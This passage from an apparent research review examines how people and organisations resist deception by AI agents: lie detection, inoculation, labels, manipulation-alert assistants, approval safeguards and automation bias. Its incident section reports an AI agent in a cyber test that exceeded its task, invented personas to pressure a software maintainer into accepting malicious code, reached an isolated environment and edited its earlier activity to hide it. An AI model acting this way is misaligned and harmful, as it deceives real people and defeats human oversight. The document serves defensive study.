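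Resilience is not always desirable, however precisely it is defined. Carpenter and colleagues point out that harmful states, such as a polluted water supply or a dictatorship, can also be very resilient. In the model of honesty, a society in which everyone is dishonest is also in a lasting state. Reformers in the quick society would have to make more than 60% of members honest before honesty could spread by itself, while just over 30% would be enough in the sturdy society. A false belief that a swarm of AI agents has planted in many communities might also be resilient, if the communities keep repeating it to each other after the agents have gone.

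## How people resist deception, and what suspicion costs

When a deceptive message gets past the filters, its effect depends largely on whether the recipient notices the deception. Psychologists disagree about how good people are at this. Some think people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, while others think people constantly check what they hear, mostly without realizing it. This disagreement matters for designing defences, because making people more suspicious can protect them from lies but can also lead them to reject the truth.

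### Believing by default

In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2014) argued that people presume honesty. Unless something prompts them, it doesn't occur to them that a speaker might be lying. This leaves them open to the occasional lie, but most communication is honest, and the presumption makes it quick. In *When to believe lies*, Levine describes a society without this presumption, in which people would get stuck assessing every piece of information that reached them.

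People are also poor at detecting lies when they try. In a typical experiment, volunteers see some people lie and others tell the truth, and judge who is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined nearly 24,500 of these judgements in a 2006 meta-analysis, and *Deceptively simple* gives the average accuracy as about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. The volunteers recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

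These figures show why believing everything can be a good policy. If one statement in 20 is a lie, someone who judges every statement as well as these volunteers did will be right about 60% of the time (0.95 × 61% + 0.05 × 47%), while someone who believes everything will be right 95% of the time. Judging produces fewer errors only if more than about 45% of statements are lies, though it can still be worthwhile if lies are rarer but do a lot of damage.

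Even 54% accuracy is probably too high an estimate for everyday life, because the experimenters have prompted people to think about lying. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives the example of research assistants who pose as ordinary participants in psychology experiments. The real participants almost never suspect them, so accuracy in detecting this deception is close to zero.

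Several things can trigger suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a statement that contradicts known facts, or a warning from someone else. According to *The Brunswik Lens Model*, if the trigger is strong enough, the listener stops presuming honesty and scrutinises the message. She concludes that it is a lie if the evidence passes some threshold, and otherwise presumes honesty again.

Suspicion alone doesn't make people better at telling lies from truths. According to Levine, suspicious listeners recognise more lies but fewer truths, and the gains and losses cancel out on average. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (2020), Mariëlle Stel and colleagues found that distrust made people less accurate, partly because they relied more on false signs of lying, such as averted eyes. Levine replied that these signs carry almost no information either way, so relying on them should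 reduce accuracy to chance, not far below it. In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) maintained that distrust had lowered accuracy for both lies and truths.

People detect lies much better when they can check a statement against facts, ask other people or draw on knowledge of the situation, which is how they usually catch lies outside the laboratory. An AI agent that writes text has no face or voice to judge, so its readers have to rely on content. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, readers barely sensed when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

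### The case for vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have evolved mechanisms for assessing what they hear. Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners, so without some protection, communication could do listeners more harm than good. Yet people everywhere communicate constantly, which suggests that they have such protection. Sperber and colleagues compare listening with walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust one another not to collide but also monitor one another's paths and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

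Much of the dispute concerns an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. Participants read invented facts about the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Gilbert distracted some participants while they read that word, and those participants later tended to remember false statements as true. He concluded that people accept a statement first and reject it only afterwards, if they have attention to spare. Sperber and colleagues object that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers repeated the experiment with statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

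Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could recognise a reason for suspicion if they weren't already watching for one. This is a good objection to the idea that people monitor nothing until something makes them suspicious, but less of a problem for a weaker version of Levine's theory, in which people monitor too little to catch a competent lie. The competing theories are hard to tell apart by experiment. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street (2024) compare truth-default theory with a rival theory that people always weigh the available evidence, and conclude that the two make many of the same predictions about behaviour.

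Researchers disagree about how worried a society should be. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviewed the experimental evidence and found that people check messages against what they already believe, consider whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and evaluate arguments critically. On this view, the more common mistake is to reject good information. A 2025 meta-analysis of news judgements supports this, finding that people doubted true news more than they believed false news (cited in Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*). Altay and Acerbi (2024), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, surveyed about 1,200 people in Britain and the United States and traced much of the alarm about misinformation to people's low opinion of other people's judgement.

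People can be discriminating and still often be deceived. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* accepts that people are discriminating but finds the claim that deception rarely works far less persuasive. AI agents give another reason to doubt that claim, because they can easily imitate what vigilant people look for. An agent can fit its message to the listener's existing beliefs, sound expert on any subject and seem endlessly patient and kind. *Misinformation reloaded?*, a 2023 commentary, called fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation overblown, but it appeared before the large experiments on persuasion in live conversation.

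### Better judgement or more doubt

A defence can reduce belief in falsehoods without making people better at recognising them. A defence should therefore be judged by discernment, the ability to tell true from false, which researchers often measure as belief in true items minus belief in false ones. The table compares two hypothetical training programmes.

| | Before training | After programme A | After programme B |
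|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in false items | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Belief in true items | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Discernment | 30 points | 40 points | 25 points |
| Mistakes per 1,000 items, if 100 are false | 310 | 300 | 435 |

Only programme A improves discernment, although the two programmes look equally good if we measure only belief in falsehoods. For every 1,000 items, programme B prevents 10 false beliefs but makes people reject 135 more truths. Programme B is therefore worth having only if believing a falsehood does more than 13.5 times as much harm as rejecting a truth. If half the items were false, the threshold would be 1.5 times, so a programme that harms readers of ordinary news could help a fraud investigator.

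Some real interventions resemble programme B. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes et al., 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in both false and accurate information.

Other trials of media literacy training, which teaches people to judge sources and claims, have been more encouraging. Guess and colleagues (2020) found that a list of tips for spotting false news improved discernment in the United States and among educated internet users in India. The improvement was still measurable several weeks later in the United States but not in India, and the tips had no effect in a rural Indian sample. Results evidently vary, so each version of the training needs to be tested on true items as well as false ones.

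### Preparing people in advance

Inoculation trains people to resist manipulation techniques. The psychologist William McGuire proposed it in 1961 by analogy with vaccines, according to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026). He reasoned that people exposed to a weakened form of an argument should be better at resisting the full-strength one. The modern version, also called prebunking, shows people mild examples of techniques such as scapegoating or false dilemmas. One field experiment placed 90-second inoculation videos before YouTube clips and reached about 5.4 million users.

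Researchers disagree about whether inoculation improves discernment. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Simchon and colleagues (2026) combined 33 experiments, with 37,075 participants in total, and found that inoculation improves discernment without making people generally distrustful. An earlier reanalysis of inoculation games had found that they only made people more sceptical. In five other studies, with 7,286 people in total, inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying it. It did not make them better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy, probably because true messages use emotion too.

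Guo and colleagues tried to solve this problem by reminding people that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. They analysed 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, in 51 languages, and sorted the persuasion strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority and fear. They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups. Those who received the full briefing read about the strategies, practised identifying them and read the reminder. Everyone rated the believability of 7 true claims and 13 false claims written by AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

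The briefing increased the average difference in belief between true and false claims by only 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. The increase was 0.42 for unfamiliar claims (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and almost zero for familiar ones. Belief in true claims was practically the same in every group, so the briefing did no harm. It may have helped people judge unfamiliar claims, but participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers. More people also dropped out of the groups that studied the strategies.

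How long inoculation lasts depends on its form. Maertens and colleagues (2025) found in five experiments with 11,759 participants that texts and videos could remain effective for a month, whereas the effect of games faded faster. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the training helped. The effect of workplace training in coping with stress also fades. In a meta-analysis cited in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025), it fell from 0.26 standard deviations soon after training to 0.07 at follow-up.

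Nearly all this evidence comes from headlines, posts and other static content, which cannot change tactics when a reader resists. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning against live AI persuaders. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI system argued against each participant's view on housing or another political question, or took a random side if the participant had no strong view. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that developers and users can instruct such systems to persuade, and that the systems may present information selectively.

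The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the system would argue for had no detectable further effect. Trust in generative AI fell by less than a point, which could be due to chance.

This is a large effect for a few sentences of warning, and it fits truth-default theory, since a general reason for suspicion was enough. But the researchers measured attitudes straight after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the protection lasts a week. They also didn't test whether the warning makes people resist good arguments as much as bad ones. The stable trust in AI is reassuring, but it doesn't show that people can tell the two apart.

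### Labels and crowd checks

Labels take less effort from people than training does, because they appear with the message. Many platforms label AI-generated posts, but knowing that AI wrote something may not change how convincing it is. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read policy arguments written by an AI system. Readers who saw a label saying so mostly believed the label, but the arguments persuaded them just as much as they persuaded readers who saw no label.

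A label may need to reveal a motive to work, as Orchinik and Rand's warning did, but revealing one is not always enough. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a shopping experiment in which the label "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the influence of paid promotion, and fewer than one in four participants noticed the steering.

Provenance marks record where a file came from. A camera or editing program can attach a cryptographically signed history that anyone can verify. An AI developer can hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its system's output. Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Generative AI Paradox* that people can remove or weaken watermarks, and that deceivers can use systems that add none. A missing mark therefore proves little. Signed histories are more useful for showing that something is genuine, for example when a broadcaster defends its own footage.

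Community Notes, the crowd-checking system on the social network X, lets contributors write short corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. An algorithm estimates each contributor's leanings from past ratings and publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a large group with one opinion can't publish whatever it likes. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts and estimated that a published note reduced later reposts by 46% and later likes by 44%. The reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller, because a lot of the sharing happens before the note appears.

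These figures measure sharing, not belief. The notes correct public posts, so crowd checking doesn't help someone talking privately to an AI agent, where no crowd sees the conversation. Crowd checking could also be vulnerable to the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Agents could spend months rating notes while posing as users on opposite political sides, then endorse the same false note.

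### When people dismiss the truth

Widespread suspicion also helps wrongdoers escape blame by calling genuine evidence fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, then read invented responses from them. Responses that called the story misinformation won back some support, including from people outside the politician's party.

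When politicians dismissed real evidence against them as fake, the tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and it didn't reduce general trust in the media. The video result may not last, because the experiments predate today's video generators and a politician's claim that AI made a recording is now more plausible.

Ferrara argues that societies could slide into either credulity, in which people believe convincing fakes, or cynicism, in which they believe nothing, including true evidence. Even people who avoid both would face an "epistemic tax", the extra effort and money needed to establish what happened. Ferrara supports this argument with cases of fraud and fabrication but did not test it. Experiments by Schiff and colleagues make part of the mechanism credible, and Hoes and colleagues' results suggest that campaigns against misinformation could add to the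 cynicism. Signed histories may help an honest accuser, but if most genuine footage carried one, a bystander's unsigned video of a real crime could be easier to dismiss.

### Assistants that screen messages

Since people rarely notice deception unaided, software could watch for it and alert them. The strongest result so far comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people asked an AI agent for advice without knowing that it was pursuing a harmful aim. For some of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted the chat with a notice. It then labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the wording, and explained the tactic and what the agent stood to gain. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the agent's aim than those of participants without DISARM.

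The design came from interviews with 12 people who tried a prototype. They used the short labels under each message but mostly ignored a panel listing every tactic so far, because it was too much to read. They also lost interest in the explanations when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the agent subtler for the main experiment. Everyone in that experiment talked to a manipulative agent, so the 78% does not show whether people would also turn against an honest agent after a false alarm.

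Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared live alerts with advance briefings. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them ten times, for instance by praising a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than the alternative. The alert was an animated dog beside the chat that barked when a separate AI system detected manipulation. Participants without any help followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. Alerts that people could dismiss reduced this to 53.7%. When people had to write a reply to each alert before continuing, the rate was 63.0%, a reduction that could be due to chance. The advance briefings had no significant effect either.

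With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the briefings, so it doesn't contradict Orchinik and Rand. More surprisingly, the alerts changed what people did without making them measurably more aware of manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering messages, even though they followed the advice in those messages 77% of the time. Asking people whether they have noticed manipulation is therefore a poor way to test whether a defence works.

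False alarms are a serious problem for assistants that run all day. The more sensitive detector that Pi and colleagues tested caught 80% of malicious conversations and raised a false alarm in about 2% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is malicious, a million conversations would produce 800 correct alarms and roughly 20,000 false ones, so one alarm in 26 would be correct. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people become used to repeated warnings and ignore them. Like the graduates of programme B, people who kept heeding the warnings would often reject honest advice.

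### Depending on the assistant

An assistant that screens for deception can be wrong or dishonest. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which inaccurate diagnostic advice made physicians less accurate at reading chest X-rays, whether they thought the advice came from an AI system or a human expert. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that mistaken monitors can steer people away from accurate content. A company that profits from steering its users can also leave its own manipulation unflagged if it supplies their assistant. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore kept their detector separate from the chatbot and chose a model with publicly available weights, which users might eventually run on their own devices.

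AI assistants from different companies may still run on the same model and share a weakness, so the same deception could get past all of them. A deceiver who knows which assistant is popular can also test messages on it until one gets through.

Guo and colleagues gave their briefings to AI models and found that small changes to an assistant's instructions can make it much worse at telling true claims from false ones. Without a briefing, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated true claims 0.88 points higher than false ones on the seven-point scale. A briefing on persuasion strategies halved the difference to 0.44, because the model became more doubtful of true claims but not of false ones. Adding the reminder that persuasive claims can be true raised the difference to 1.96. Users who never see these instructions can't easily tell whether their assistant is good at spotting false claims or just doubts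 claims in general.

Developers can at least test for this. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) proposes a method for testing AI agents when users try to change an agent's mind, either to correct a real mistake or to manipulate the agent. An agent that rarely gives way may be resisting corrections as well as manipulation. The method therefore measures how much more readily the agent yields to corrections than to manipulation, separately from how readily it yields overall. Tests of screening assistants could use the same approach by including honest messages alongside deceptive ones.

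People may also stop checking for deception themselves. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, warn that relying on AI agents for knowledge could cause "cognitive deskilling". Suppose someone notices 30% of deceptions unaided and her assistant independently notices 80%. If she stays alert, 14% get past both of them, and if she leaves everything to the assistant, 20% do. She would hardly notice the difference day to day. But if a deceiver learned to fool the assistant every time, she would still catch 30% of the deceptions by staying alert, and none if she relied on the assistant alone.

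Liu and colleagues suggest that people keep in practice by making their own judgement before seeing the AI system's advice, and by training with advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. In a 199-person experiment they cite, interfaces that forced people to think first reduced overreliance, but people liked them less, which may be why such interfaces are hard to sustain. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no clear benefit from compulsory replies. Their trial, like Smith and colleagues', measured people's responses around a single session with the chatbot, which is too short to show whether months of help from an assistant would make people better or worse at noticing deception on their own.

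## How organisations keep working when some of what they are told is false

An organisation can keep working even if employees miss some lies, by arranging its work so that one person's mistake does limited damage and somebody else has a chance to correct it. Researchers who study accidents in places such as power stations and hospitals have worked on this problem for decades. They mostly considered broken parts and honest mistakes, so their advice needs some adapting to deal with deliberate deception.

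### What safety research offers

In the 1980s, researchers in California began studying organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, that ran dangerous technology with surprisingly few accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described five of their habits in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Members treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to what happens on the front line, prepare to contain errors they can't prevent, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do, regardless of rank.

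These habits could also help against deceptive AI agents. If a supplier changes its bank details twice in a month, an office with the first two habits would investigate instead of assuming the supplier is disorganised. Letting the best-informed person decide helps because impersonators often pose as someone senior. A clerk who knows the supplier can refuse a payment that a director appears to have requested.

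The evidence for these habits comes mainly from case studies of organisations chosen because they were already doing well, so it doesn't prove that the habits caused the success. Deck crews on a carrier can also see the aircraft for themselves, whereas an accounts department deals with its suppliers mostly through messages, which a deceiver can forge.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful. He argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, especially if the parts are so tightly coupled that there is little spare time or capacity to catch an error. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects "normal AI accidents" for the same reason, since firms are adding fast, unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex. Jackson cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which only one in five companies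 using AI said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. If Perrow is right, a firm can't foresee every way a false message might spread through its systems, but it can still slow it down.

Resilience engineering, a field that Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped found in the 2000s, starts from everyday work. Hollnagel describes a resilient organisation as one that can respond to events, monitor for trouble, learn from experience and anticipate what may happen. He argues that things usually go well because people adjust their work to circumstances, including by trading thoroughness for speed. A clerk who pays an urgent invoice before the paperwork arrives is usually being helpful, but a deceiver can exploit that helpfulness. Managers therefore need to know how staff actually handle urgent requests, which may differ from the procedure in the manual.

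In 2015, Woods distinguished four meanings of resilience. The first two are returning to normal after a shock and robustness. The third, which Woods called "graceful extensibility", is the capacity to stretch when events go beyond what anybody planned for. The fourth, "sustained adaptability", is the capacity to keep adapting over the years as conditions change.

Woods considered the capacity to stretch especially important because every organisation will eventually meet something beyond its limits. A brittle organisation works well up to its limit and then fails suddenly. For example, an accounts team that can verify 20 doubtful payments a day might receive 60 one morning. A brittle team would either approve the extra 40 without checking them or stop paying anybody. A team that can stretch would borrow colleagues from another department, postpone routine work and verify the largest payments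 first. It can do this only if someone has already trained those colleagues and authorised the team's manager to call on them.

### Separating a message from its consequences

The simplest safeguard is to confirm an unusual request through a second channel, for example by calling the supposed sender on a number from the company directory. A deceiver then has to control both channels. The safeguard fails if the deceiver supplies the second channel, perhaps by including a phone number in the message or arranging a meeting. It can also fail if one compromised AI assistant handles both the sender's email and calls.

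Organisations can separate duties, so that the person who requests a payment can't approve it. If two approvers each miss 30% of deceptive requests and judge independently, only 9% get past both. But people tend to check less carefully when they know a colleague has already checked. If the second approver signs half the requests without reading them, 19.5% get through. If both approvers are AI agents built on the same model, they may miss the same requests, which would bring the figure closer to 30%.

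A delay before irreversible acts gives people time to notice a mistake. If a bank transfer is held until the next morning, the organisation can cancel it overnight, but it may be unable to recover the money once the transfer has gone. Delaying everything would backfire, because staff would soon find ways around the rule. Even a well-chosen delay is useless if nobody uses the time to check, or if anyone can have it waived by claiming to be in a hurry.

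Organisations can limit what a single message can trigger. For example, an AI agent that reads incoming email should not be able to change a supplier's bank details on the basis of one email. Spending limits are easy to get around if they apply only to single payments. An agent limited to £1,000 per payment can still lose £500,000 in an hour by making 500 payments. Spending limits have to cover the total paid over a period and the total paid to any one recipient.

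### Stopping work and taking over

None of these safeguards helps much if staff are afraid to use them. Weick and Sutcliffe tell of a sailor on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to land bases until the crew found the tool. The next day, the sailor received a formal commendation for owning up.

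An office that wants employees to stop suspicious payments needs to protect those who do, even when the payment turns out to be genuine. Liu and colleagues recommend explicit protection for anyone who slows work down to raise a concern about an AI system. They cite Amy Edmondson's study of 51 manufacturing teams, in which teams whose members felt safe to speak up did more to learn from their mistakes. The study found an association, so it can't show whether feeling safe led to more learning or the reverse.

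Deceivers can also exploit employees' freedom to stop work. An agent that can't get a false invoice paid could still raise enough false suspicions to delay payment of genuine invoices. One defence is to let any employee pause a single transaction for a few hours, but require a second person to extend the pause or stop a whole department's payments.

Pausing and checking take time, which busy staff don't have, and delays grow sharply as the workload nears the most that staff can handle. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with requests arriving at random, the average time from a request's arrival to its completion is 1/(*m* − *n*) days, where *m* is the number of requests staff can handle per day and *n* is the number that arrive. If staff can handle 20 a day and receive 16, each request takes a quarter of a day on average. If they receive 19, each takes a full day on average. If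 they receive 20 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

A manager who removes most of a team's idle time makes every check about four times slower, which gives anyone in a hurry more reason to skip it. Many efficiency drives cut idle time first because it looks like waste on an ordinary day. A deceiver could also overload a team deliberately, since AI agents can write plausible requests at almost no cost, and hide the important request among the rest.

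Organisations also need people who can do the work if they have to switch off a deceptive or compromised AI system. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to take over in the hardest situations but takes away the practice they would need to do so. Liu and colleagues suggest giving less experienced workers occasional tasks without AI, which would show whether they are learning from the system or only relying on it. They also recommend rehearsing for periods when the system is unavailable or producing poor results.

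A smooth rehearsal can give false comfort. Liu and colleagues warn that a team may look well coordinated when every difficult case goes to the same specialist, who may be busy or absent in a real emergency. A team of five that processes 1,000 invoices a day with an AI system and 200 without it will also fall behind once it switches the system off, however skilled its members are. The organisation has to decide beforehand which 200 matter most, such as wages and medical supplies.

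### A student, a maintainer and an AI agent

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI deliberately allowed the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of those runs involved Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

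In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to an open-source program. Anyone can suggest changes to such a program, but a maintainer must approve them. The agent invented several people who pressed a maintainer to approve its code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agent's persistence in pursuing a difficult goal, and cannot say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

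A Reuters article published by Carrier Management (2026) describes the incident from the perspective of Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. Demir had failed to get an internship and was looking for projects to improve his portfolio when he came across the proposed change, recognised it as malicious and posted a public warning. The agent replied from two accounts, posing on one as an engineer in Germany, and argued that he was wrong. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he had accused someone unfairly. He checked again with the help of Anthropic's Claude chatbot, then stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

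AISI also credits a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. This precaution was sensible, because a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), indicates that the agent briefly had access to that environment. The episode lasted about a day and a half, during which the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

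AISI's handling of the incident was mixed. When its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, staff stopped every run within an hour. But the agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In Woods's terms, AISI was good at responding but less good at sustained adaptability. In October, AISI (2026) reported that it had improved its monitoring and isolation of tests, and confirmed that the incident had caused no real-world harm. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber testing, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

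### The Arup fraud

The engineering firm Arup was less fortunate. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain and mentioned a secret transaction. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), he first suspected phishing, but dropped his doubts after joining a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. The other participants were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people.

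Over about a week, he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about £20 million) to five bank accounts, the South China Morning Post reported. According to Dezeen, he discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with the firm's headquarters. All 15 payments had gone through by the time the police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

Both victims were rightly suspicious at the start, and in both cases the deceiver responded by producing more people who seemed to agree. The student could check the code itself, which the deceiver could not explain away. The Arup employee checked the message against a video meeting that the fraudsters had staged, so they controlled both channels. The meeting must have felt like independent confirmation, and a few years earlier a video call with several colleagues would have been good evidence. He contacted headquarters,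 a channel the fraudsters did not control, only after it was too late.

At Arup, secrecy probably mattered as much as the quality of the fakes. The proposed code was public, so a stranger with no role in the project could raise the alarm. The instruction to keep the transaction secret stopped other people at Arup from doing the same. Organisations can respond by treating a request for secrecy as a reason for an extra check. They might name a few people at headquarters whom any employee may consult about any payment, however confidential.

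The two cases also differed in who had to approve an action. In the software project, a change suggested by one person could not enter the program until another person, a maintainer, accepted it. The published accounts of the Arup fraud mention no second person who had to approve the transfers. Arup may have required a second approval, and the employee or the fraudsters may have found a way around it.

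A delay alone would not have protected Arup. The fraud took a week, far longer than the attack on the software project, and time helped only where somebody used it to check. A limit on the total amount that unconfirmed instructions could move would have been more useful. With a limit of HK$5 million a day, a week of deception would have cost at most HK$35 million.

The software project was also lucky, because its defence depended on a student who happened to be looking for work and refused to back down. A similar project with no curious visitors that week might have accepted the code. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the defence nearly failed and relied on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

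Arup lost £20 million to the fraud, but told the South China Morning Post that its financial stability and business operations were not affected. If the function that matters is designing buildings, Arup was resilient. It has over 18,000 employees (Fortune, 2024), and a firm that large can survive such a loss. A firm with 50 employees might have closed, so smaller organisations need tighter limits on what one deceived person can do.

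### Why staff start ignoring alarms

Few organisations can check everything in response to cases like Arup's, so many use an automatic check to decide which requests a person should review. Because deceptive requests are rare, even a good check raises mostly false alarms.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 requests, 10 of which are deceptive. Its check catches 95% of the deceptive requests and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

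| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deceptive requests | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 9,990 honest requests | about 200 | about 9,790 |

Only one alarm in 22 is correct, so a clerk who follows up every alarm will usually be bothering an honest supplier for nothing.

In experiments that James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995, most participants responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true. If the clerks did the same, they would follow up about 4.5% of alarms and catch fewer than one of the ten deceptions, even though the check flags 95% of the deceptions. Bliss and colleagues studied much more common events, so the real follow-up rate may be higher. But even diligent clerks could miss most of the deceptions this way, because each alarm they ignored would probably be false.

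Making the check more sensitive hardly helps. If it caught 99% of deceptions instead of 95%, one alarm in 21 would be correct. Cutting the share of honest requests it flags from 2% to 1% would help more, making about one alarm in 11 correct. A second check would help even more if it were independent of the first. Applying one with the same accuracy to the 209 flagged requests would leave about nine deceptive requests and four honest ones, so staff would have good reason to take those 13 alarms seriously. However, the second check would wrongly clear about one in 20 of the deceptions the first had caught.

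How much checking is worthwhile also depends on how much money is at stake. Suppose following up a request costs £20 of staff time and always reveals the truth. About one in 22 requests that raise an alarm is deceptive, so following them up is worthwhile when more than about £440 is at risk (22 × £20). Among requests that raise no alarm, about one in 19,600 is deceptive, so following those up is worthwhile only above roughly £390,000. The transfers in the Arup fraud averaged about £1.3 million. With these invented error rates, a transfer of that size would justify a telephone call to headquarters even if nobody suspected anything.

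A deceiver who learns a fixed threshold for checks can keep each request just below it. Checking some smaller requests at random makes this riskier. The amount of money is also an imperfect measure of what is at stake, since a request to change a supplier's bank details moves no money itself but can redirect every later payment.

The share of requests that are deceptive can also change. If it rose from 10 to 100 in every 10,000, about one alarm in three would be correct, and the check would deserve attention. Staff who had spent years learning to ignore it might take a while to notice. Someone therefore has to keep measuring how many alarms are correct, which requires staff to keep investigating at least a sample of them.

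### When people approve bad advice

Most of these safeguards leave the final decision to a person, who increasingly has a recommendation from an AI system. Psychologists call the tendency to go along with an automated system instead of seeking or believing other evidence "automation bias". It is probably the most important limit on human checking, because it affects even people who are present, trained and officially in charge.

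Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed in 1999 that people can rely too heavily on automated aids. In a simulated flying task, some participants had an aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to alert participants to an event, they were more likely to miss it than those without the aid. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations, even when these contradicted instruments they had been told were completely reliable.

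Expertise offers only partial protection against bad advice. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

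Adding a second person may not help either. In a later flight experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems the automated aid had not mentioned and to follow its wrong directions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong directions, but not how often they missed problems. This matters because successful deception often triggers no warning. Staff may learn to question an AI system that recommends a strange payment, but still assume that all is well when it raises no objection.

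These experiments mostly tested systems that were wrong by design or by accident, and none involved an AI agent that was trying to get its own proposals approved. Such an agent could choose what the reviewer sees and write an explanation that makes approval seem reasonable, so the experiments may understate the problem. They may also overstate it, because many participants had no career or savings at stake, and some people are more careful when they do.

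A human reviewer may add little to an automatic check if seeing its result makes them less likely to spot deception. If the check misses 5% of deceptions and a reviewer working alone would catch 70%, the two together should let only 1.5% through. But if seeing the word "approved" reduces the reviewer's detection rate to 20%, they let 4% through, and the organisation has paid for a full review that catches only one more deception in every hundred.

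People who review an AI system's decisions can get worse at catching its errors as the system becomes more accurate, because they almost never see it fail. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airports address this problem partly by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security screeners examine. An office could similarly mark harmless false requests as approved by its AI system, mix them with real ones, and record how many its reviewers catch. It would need to change the false requests often, because reviewers may otherwise learn to recognise the tests without getting better at recognising deception.

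## Groups of people and AI agents with deceivers among them

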